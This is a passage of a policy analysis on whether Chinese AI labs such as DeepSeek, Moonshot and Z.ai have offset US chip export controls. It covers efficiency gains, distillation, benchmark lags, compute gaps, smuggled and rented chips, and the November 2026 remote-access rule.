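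|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model, and it took less work. The reinforcement learning run generated over five million answers, while distillation trained the model on 800,000 examples, using each two or three times. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model on both mathematics tests, though it started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

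Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4.3 billion tokens three times takes about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. This figure excludes the compute used to train the Qwen base model. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which at this size comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's pre-training. The experiment shows that a company with a strong base model can add reasoning with very little extra compute once someone else has a reasoning model, but it does not show that distillation can replace the base model.

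The compute saved by distillation also depends heavily on the test. Ho calculates from these results that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on graduate-level science, and by factors of hundreds or more on MATH. Ho therefore looks for cases where the smaller model kept most of its teacher's abilities across many tasks. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

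This evidence is the basis for Ho's guess of a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities. If deliberate distillation saved DeepSeek threefold, its other methods and the field's general progress would have to account for only about a threefold difference from o1, instead of tenfold. But there is little evidence of deliberate distillation in the original R1, and any accidental benefit from answers on web pages was probably smaller, since they were mixed into 14.8 trillion tokens of other text in V3's training data.

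## Chinese and American models since R1

Nearly two years of newer models are now available to check whether R1 began a trend. If efficiency offsets restricted hardware, Chinese developers should have kept pace with the American frontier, or gained on it, while the compute gap stayed the same or grew. Both the capability lag and the compute gap matter, because a steady lag requires no special efficiency if the compute gap is also steady and both sides use the same methods.

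### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones using an index that combines many benchmarks. By this measure, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, and Chinese models trailed them by an average of 7 months, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The gap also changed a lot within a year. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released four models that scored about 145 on the index, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released in April. These scores are accurate to within about three points, but China's best models had clearly stopped gaining for a few months.

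DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the largest version, V4-Pro, about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the same model about eight months behind. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found V4-Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

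In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of building web pages. But it scored below both on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 to Fable 5's 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 58.9, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

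The blogger scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on both indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between two Anthropic models that were 37 and 49 days older, a lag of about a month and a half. On the Epoch AI index, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months older.

Most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

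| Estimate | Models and tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models, Epoch AI's index | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | V4-Pro, reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | V4-Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | K3, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index | 4 |
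| scaling01, July 2026 | Trend lines for each country's best models, Epoch AI's index | 6.1 |

Chinese models were therefore probably three to eight months behind American ones for most of 2026. That is no worse than the earlier average and may be a little better, but any improvement is hard to separate from differences between tests. Recorded Future (2025) had already estimated a lag of three to six months in May 2025, and K3's lag was more than three times as long on Epoch AI's index as on Artificial Analysis's.

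Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see a much clearer trend. They ran different benchmarks for each of three eras and found that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model halved from one era to the next. An open model needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. However, GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, stayed ahead for six months. The open model that caught up in the first era was Llama 3.1-405B, from Meta, an American company with plenty of chips. Chinese models caught up in only the other two eras, which are too few to establish that the time keeps halving.

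### Why the lag is hard to measure

Public benchmarks probably overstate how well Chinese models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. Developers can build training exercises that closely resemble public questions. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

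K3's ranking also depends on which subjects are tested. Coding and other agentic tasks, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. It also performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although their own tests may place K3 above it.

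New models arrive every few weeks or months, so the measured lag grows by a day each day that the follower releases nothing, then drops suddenly with a new release. To smooth out these jumps, scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's best models and got a lag of 6.1 months on Epoch AI's index, somewhat longer than K3's own lag.

American companies also use their models before releasing them publicly. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected customers got it on 7 April, and the related Fable 5 reached the public in June. A lag measured from public releases therefore leaves out about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. The trend lines suggest that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

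But delays like this are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the published one, but they may not change the trend much.

### Whether the compute gap has grown

Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion. These figures come from an article by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). Moonshot, one of the better-funded Chinese start-ups, raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had annual recurring revenue of just over $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

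*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's compute at 74%. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the American AI industry had three times as much deployed compute as China's in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. China also divides its smaller total among more companies. Five developers control most American training compute, while in China even the food-delivery company Meituan trains its own large models.

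Anson Ho of Epoch AI is less sure that the gap has widened. Ho's weak guess in April 2026 was that the overall gap between Chinese and American developers had not changed much, which would explain why the lag had not changed much either. The gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models fit this description:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
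|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

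Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 8 times as much compute as R1, and GPT-5 took about 14 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much as R1 for the same score, which suggests that xAI used its compute inefficiently and makes Grok 3 a poor choice for measuring the gap between Chinese and American models.

Chinese developers gained about six points in 2025 with almost no increase in training compute, so they must have improved their methods or data, or learned more from other models. OpenAI and Alibaba trained models with the same amount of compute within weeks of each other, and Alibaba's model scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run and kept its best work for GPT-5, so this is only weak evidence that Alibaba had better methods.

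Training runs grew again in 2026. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro used about three times as much pre-training compute as V3 did 16 months earlier, an increase of roughly 2.2-fold a year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown much faster, at about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek has probably been falling behind in compute. However, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, so those models used at most about ten times as much compute as V4-Pro.

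### What DeepSeek and Moonshot changed

The main efficiency gains in V3.2 and V4 are on long texts. In standard attention, the work per token grows with the length of the text. V3.2 introduced sparse attention, in which a small component that needs little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention step then processes only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

V4 also compresses the stored information about earlier tokens. Some layers merge each short run of tokens into one entry and then select among the entries as V3.2 does. Other layers merge much longer runs and use all the entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed because these usually matter most.

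DeepSeek estimates that for a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens, even though V4-Pro is the larger model. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the memory. These savings are largest for very long texts and help inference and reasoning training much more than ordinary pre-training. They let DeepSeek serve more users per chip, but they don't mean that it could train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute.

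V4 stores most of its expert parameters as 4-bit numbers, half the size of V3's. This saves memory, but current chips multiply the 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make this multiplication a third more efficient.

DeepSeek also found a better way to cope with slow links. V4 divides its experts into small groups, and a chip starts computing for one group while data for the next is still arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as in a strong conventional version, and up to 1.96 times in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It also removed V3's limit on how many servers a token's experts could be in, so at least one of DeepSeek's hardware compromises was temporary.

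Comparing base models gives a rough idea of the savings in pre-training. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that V3.1, the version before V3.2, took 3.6 × 10^24. Because V4-Flash was also somewhat better, DeepSeek's efficiency improved by a factor of at least 1.4. The true gain is larger by an unknown amount, but a factor of 1.4 is modest for more than a year of work.

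Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot estimates that changes to the design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, released a year earlier.

genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, explains the main changes. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every token, so doubling the length of a text only doubles their work. Each layer can also draw directly on much earlier layers, whose information would otherwise fade on its way through the network. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token.

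A 2.5-fold gain in a year is useful, but it is slightly below the threefold rate at the low end of most estimates for the whole field and far below Ho's guess of tenfold. The figure covers less than those estimates do because it leaves out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Still, Moonshot's own figure is not evidence that the company improved its methods faster than its American rivals.

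K3 also took much more compute than earlier Kimi models. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. In that case, more compute would have contributed more to K3's pre-training than better methods did. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues in its report that open models have fallen behind in the size of their training runs and that the gap to closed models will widen unless this changes. This is strong evidence that Moonshot, one of China's best developers, does not think efficiency is enough.

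Moonshot was still short of chips after training K3 and had to stop accepting new subscribers. It charged $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Low Chinese prices partly reflect efficient inference, but they also depend on each company's profit margin, so they are a poor measure of the compute behind a model.

### The estimate of a four- to sevenfold advantage

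Azhar and Petrovic argue that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to become exceptionally efficient. They estimate that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

They reason that China's compute at the end of 2025 was about equal to America's two years earlier. China used perhaps half of its compute to serve users, leaving about as much for training as American developers had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models would have been at least two years behind. DeepSeek estimated the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI estimated it at eight months.

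A short calculation gives nearly the same range as theirs. China's compute matched America's of two years earlier and was an eighth of America's current total, so the American total must have grown about 2.8-fold a year. Based on compute alone, Chinese models should have been 24 months behind. If they were only 8 months behind, they were 16 months ahead of that prediction, which at the same growth rate is a factor of 4. If the expected lag was 30 months, because of the compute used for inference, they were 22 months ahead and the factor is 6.7.

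The weakness is the assumption that methods stay the same. When a Chinese developer matches an American model from eight months ago, it has the benefit of eight months of newer methods, most of which American developers have too. The calculation counts this shared progress as a Chinese advantage. Allowing for it gives the gain that Chinese developers would need from something their rivals lack:

private gain = compute gap ÷ (yearly growth in the leader's effective compute)^(lag in years)

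With an eightfold compute gap and American compute growing 2.8-fold a year, the results are:

| Lag | If methods do not improve | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 1.9 | none |

The first column of results roughly matches Azhar and Petrovic's range. The other columns are lower, and if we assume both CAISI's lag and rapid progress in methods, nothing is left to explain. If Chinese developers use a larger share of their compute for inference than American developers do, the training gap is wider than eightfold and all the factors rise in proportion. But the claim that they do relies on an estimate that China was processing 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, which the Chinese editors pointed out is about twice the official rate.

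The trend over time is better evidence that something has offset the restrictions. If the compute gap grew from threefold to eightfold and both sides used the same methods, the lag should have roughly doubled. It would have grown from 4 months to 7.5 if methods improved tenfold a year, or from 6 months to 12 if they improved threefold. There is no sign of such an increase. To keep the lag constant, Chinese developers would have needed an extra 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. However, some of them started later than their American rivals and may have been making up for that. If Ho is right that the compute gap between developers hardly changed, they needed no extra gain.

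Azhar and Petrovic do describe a plausible source of efficiency. Chinese companies publish their methods, and researchers move between companies, so good ideas spread quickly. Within about a year of DeepSeek introducing latent attention, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and Ant Group had used it in their own models. This saves each company some experiments. But American companies can read the same papers, and Fortune reports that one of them, Thinking Machines, used a Kimi model to generate some of the early training data for its own model.

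### Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips

The factors in the table cover everything that Chinese developers gained and their rivals did not, including distillation and any chips missing from the eightfold estimate. If China had 50% more compute than estimated, the gap would be 5.3-fold and every factor would fall by a third.

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in other countries. Azhar and Petrovic describe data centres in Malaysia and Singapore as an important addition to China's compute, and their total may already include some of them. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add that a Chinese company could even build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented compute. Rented compute could explain a large part of the remaining factor,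 because a developer can train on a rented chip just as well as on one it owns.

**Smuggled chips.** Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, this equals about a million H100s. The same power would run fewer chips of a newer model, though each would be faster. The total would be very large by Chinese standards, but Anthropic alone had recently signed agreements for more than 10 gigawatts.

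The estimate rests mostly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. The public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China recorded importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded exporting to China. Countries count such trade differently, and the category includes ordinary servers, but the average price per unit was high enough to suggest AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, this would be about 220,000 chips, or a fifth of the million chips in the estimate. The statistics are good evidence of large-scale smuggling but don't confirm the full 1.5 gigawatts.

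If the estimate of an eightfold compute gap excludes the smuggled chips, and those chips doubled China's compute, the gap would be fourfold. With a four-month lag, the apparent efficiency advantage would then fall from a factor of 3.9 to about 2 if methods improve threefold a year, and from 2.6 to 1.3 if they improve tenfold. Smuggling could account for about half of the apparent advantage, or much less if the estimate already includes the chips.

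**Legal purchases.** Moonshot disclosed that it ran some of its tests of K3 on H20s and also used chips from an unnamed second supplier, as Tom's Hardware noted when the model was released. These disclosures don't show which chips trained K3, but legal chips could have been enough. At 35% of their maximum speed, 40,000 H20s could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in under four months. K3 is therefore not evidence of smuggling, nor is it much evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without American chips. The national totals presumably include legal chips already, so these chips do little to reduce the factors in the table.

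**Huawei and other Chinese chips.** Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR from March 2026, roughly matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Azhar and Petrovic report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, about a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's own system for connecting hundreds of chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips can still run models for users, which frees Nvidia's chips for training. Like legal purchases, they should already be in the totals, so they explain why China's compute was not even lower but do not change the factors.

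Distillation could account for much of the remaining factor. The Decoder reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If undercounted chips reduced a factor of 3.9 to 2.6 and distillation halved the compute needed, Chinese developers' own methods would need to be only 1.3 times as efficient as their rivals'. If distillation reduces compute several-fold, as Ho guesses, their methods could even be less efficient. Chinese developers may still have a real advantage in some methods, such as attention for long texts, but their results since R1 can be explained without an advantage large enough to replace most of the chips they lack.

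## What happened when the restrictions tightened

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, their progress should slow when the rules tighten and speed up when they loosen. Rule changes should have little effect if better methods can easily replace chips. The United States both tightened and loosened the rules between January 2025 and December 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

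### Rule changes from January 2025

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence needed to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government announces it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
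| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for large amounts of compute that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction in a regulatory filing on 15 April 2025. In mid-July it announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, loosened the restrictions further by ending the Bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences for the H200. This chip has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory.

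None of these changes was a clean test. The H20 ban lasted about three months, roughly as long as one training run, and Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had. Alibaba released a strong reasoning model just as the ban ended. The best Chinese scores then stalled in the second half of 2025, when the H20 was legal again. The ban may have had a delayed effect, but many other things could explain a stall of a few months.

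The loosening in 2026 is hard to judge because chips approved for sale did not always reach China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s despite having some licences. The Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

All of the changes that took effect before November 2026 concerned chips shipped to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips elsewhere. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot looking for Nvidia chips in Europe as late as 6 November, which American law then allowed. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

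The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the end of this arrangement on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Bureau's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

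The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), compute counts as significant above 12 million points on the Bureau's arithmetic score for chips. The total covers a whole data centre, or several that share work over a network. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

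At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat V3's pre-training and about two and a half years to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the rough estimate for Kimi K3. The limit therefore allows a run like the one behind R1, but not one that would keep up with the models of 2026.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit could continue after 19 November, but they have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule applies to exports, so it does not stop a Chinese company from using a data centre inside the United States.

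Suppliers and lenders acted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In its first weeks, the rule probably reduced Chinese companies' planned growth in compute more than the compute they were already using. One American think tank had expected their overseas compute to nearly triple during 2027.

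### What Chinese developers said and did

On 26 November Reuters reported the most specific effects, citing people familiar with the companies. According to the story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual gap of about six months between its major releases to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest. Cornelißen, citing The Information, adds that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial in developing K3.

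A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as K3 did. The company's newest model would be three months old on average with a release every six months, and six months old with a release every twelve.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The release was delayed, and one of the people who spoke to Reuters said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

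On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, the design reduces the parameters needed by a factor of 2.7 to 4, which would be an impressive response to a shortage of memory and chips. But parameters are a poor measure of compute in mixture-of-experts models, and the claim is Z.ai's own. Z.ai is also still training a model with 3 trillion parameters, which suggests that the smaller one is not as good in every way.

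Larger companies spoke publicly. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to compute. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might lower its long-term data centre target. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028.

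DeepSeek's users noticed a shortage before the rule took effect. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday 15 November. Some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and closed long conversations after a week or less of inactivity. In its notices, DeepSeek gave a lack of computing power as the reason.

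Growing demand probably explains much of this. Yicai (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Two months earlier, the weekly figure was 15.8 trillion. DeepSeek had also suffered at least five full or partial outages since the start of October, one lasting five hours.

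In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Two years later, according to Yicai, Liang told investors that the team knew which direction to take and how to train its models, and that computing power was the real limit.

DeepSeek's finances support Liang's account, although a founder who is raising money has a reason to stress how much compute the company needs. The company reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in October 2026 and still had to turn users away in November. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who says that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips because SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity. Chips therefore seem to be a tighter constraint than money.

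### Why users and experiments lose compute first

A final training run needs a fixed amount of compute for a few months, and companies usually protect that compute because a half-trained model is of little use. User demand is not fixed, and it grows fastest when a model is good.

Serving a model's users can quickly take more arithmetic than training it did. Inference needs only the prediction step, so processing three tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training on one. The 59.2 trillion tokens that V4.1 Flash processed on one platform in a week therefore took about as much arithmetic as training it on 20 trillion. If DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as it did V4-Pro, serving that platform's users for less than two weeks would take as much arithmetic as the model's entire pre-training.

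DeepSeek's own costs were lower than this figure. OpenRouter may send some requests to other companies that host the model, and software can reuse stored results when the same text repeats. But the figure leaves out everyone who uses DeepSeek's app and website.

Experiments are even easier to cut than service to users, since nobody outside the company notices a cancelled trial run. The damage appears later, when the developer lacks methods that those experiments would have uncovered. The first visible signs of a shortage may therefore be usage limits and outages. A good model released soon after restrictions tighten is weak evidence that the tightening failed, because its developer probably did most of the experiments beforehand.

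Moonshot's search for chips in Europe fits this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company mainly wanted inference capacity, though it also asked about training clusters.

The November rule is unusual because it directly targets the largest training runs. A rented cluster just under the limit could still finish a test run like DeepSeek's larger ones for V3 in three to four days. Inference does not need fast links between sites, so a company might also serve its users from small clusters rented from many unrelated operators, although the Bureau could treat sites that share work as linked. But a frontier training run has to move to China or another exempt location. If it moves to China, it takes chips away from users and experiments there, so the shortage again falls on them.

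### How much the early reports prove

Few of the reported effects can be results of the new rule:

| Reported effect | Date | Could the November rule be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek limits free users | 15–16 November | No, the limits came before it took effect |
| Tencent and Alibaba warn of delays | 18–19 November | Yes, but these are forecasts |
| Suppliers and lenders pull back | Late November | Probably, along with fear of enforcement |
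| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | 26 November | Hardly, because the model was already late |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Not yet known | Yes, if it happens |
| Moonshot takes a year between models | Not yet known | Yes, if all overseas access ends |

The claims about Z.ai and Moonshot come from anonymous sources. People at a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington, and a company that wants the rule softened has a reason to exaggerate its effects. A company trying to attract customers has a reason to play down those effects, so claims about GLM-5.4 also call for caution. Lau's and Wu's statements deserve somewhat more weight, since executives of listed companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but they also benefit from lowering expectations early.

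Moonshot's estimate is also larger than a simple national calculation gives. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. Losing all of it would widen the compute gap with the United States by a factor of 1.4. If American compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the loss would add about two months to China's lag when methods improve threefold a year, and a little over one month when they improve tenfold. Losing the future growth of that overseas compute would lengthen the lag further.

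Individual companies can differ greatly from the average, though. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have their own data centres in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent from these rivals. If Moonshot got half its compute abroad and lost it, a training run of the same size would take twice as long. Moonshot's release interval could therefore plausibly double, but that would be a poor guide to the whole industry.

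At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to distil from their models, and Nvidia became more cautious after the controversy over its sales to China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the limits on chips and on distillation as a single squeeze. The companies may experience them that way, but the overlap makes the effects very hard to separate.

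### Telling scarce chips from lost distillation

The two causes should leave different traces over the next year:

| What to watch | If chips are the main problem | If lost distillation is |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies fall behind | Those that rent chips more than those that own them | Those that relied most on American models' outputs |
| Base models, before post-training | Training runs stop growing and scores slip | Scores stay closer to the trend |
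| Service to users | Tighter limits and higher prices | Little change |
| What happens when more chips arrive | Releases speed up | Delays continue |

Comparing base models would be useful because developers use distilled answers heavily in post-training. The comparison would be imperfect because some developers also include text written by other models in their pre-training data. Usage limits are ambiguous too, since either popularity or a lack of chips can cause them.

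Licensing decisions around the 17 February deadline could help show whether a lack of chips is causing the delays. If the Bureau lets some data centres keep their Chinese customers, those customers will have compute but still face the safeguards against distillation. The 600,000 H200s would be a better test. If the Chinese government admits them and the delays end within a few months, a lack of chips was probably the main cause.

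Any slowdown may also fade as Chinese factories make more accelerators. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the rule to reduce supply in the short term but increase the incentive to develop Chinese chips. A recovery in 2028, when Alibaba expects its cloud growth to return to normal, could therefore come from new hardware as easily as from better algorithms.

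If the lag on private tests stayed steady for a year or more while the compute gap grew and the safeguards against distillation held, it would be much harder to credit the result to American models.

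## What R1 was said to prove about export controls

Within about two weeks of R1's release, policy analysts had drawn firm and opposite conclusions about export controls. Several knew the rules or the technology unusually well, so their judgements deserve some weight. But they were all working from the same few facts, and some had already taken a position on the controls. Amodei, for example, had called for stricter ones a few weeks earlier. Some of their claims can now be checked against nearly two years of later evidence.

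### The claim that scarcity drove innovation

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argued against the controls, saying they might be speeding up Chinese AI. Companies with almost unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, Brookings argued, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods because they couldn't just add more chips. Brookings also expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, which would give it both plentiful hardware and efficient algorithms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepted that the controls reduce Chinese laboratories' compute, but argued that the laboratories are adapting to hardware limits rather than being held back by them.

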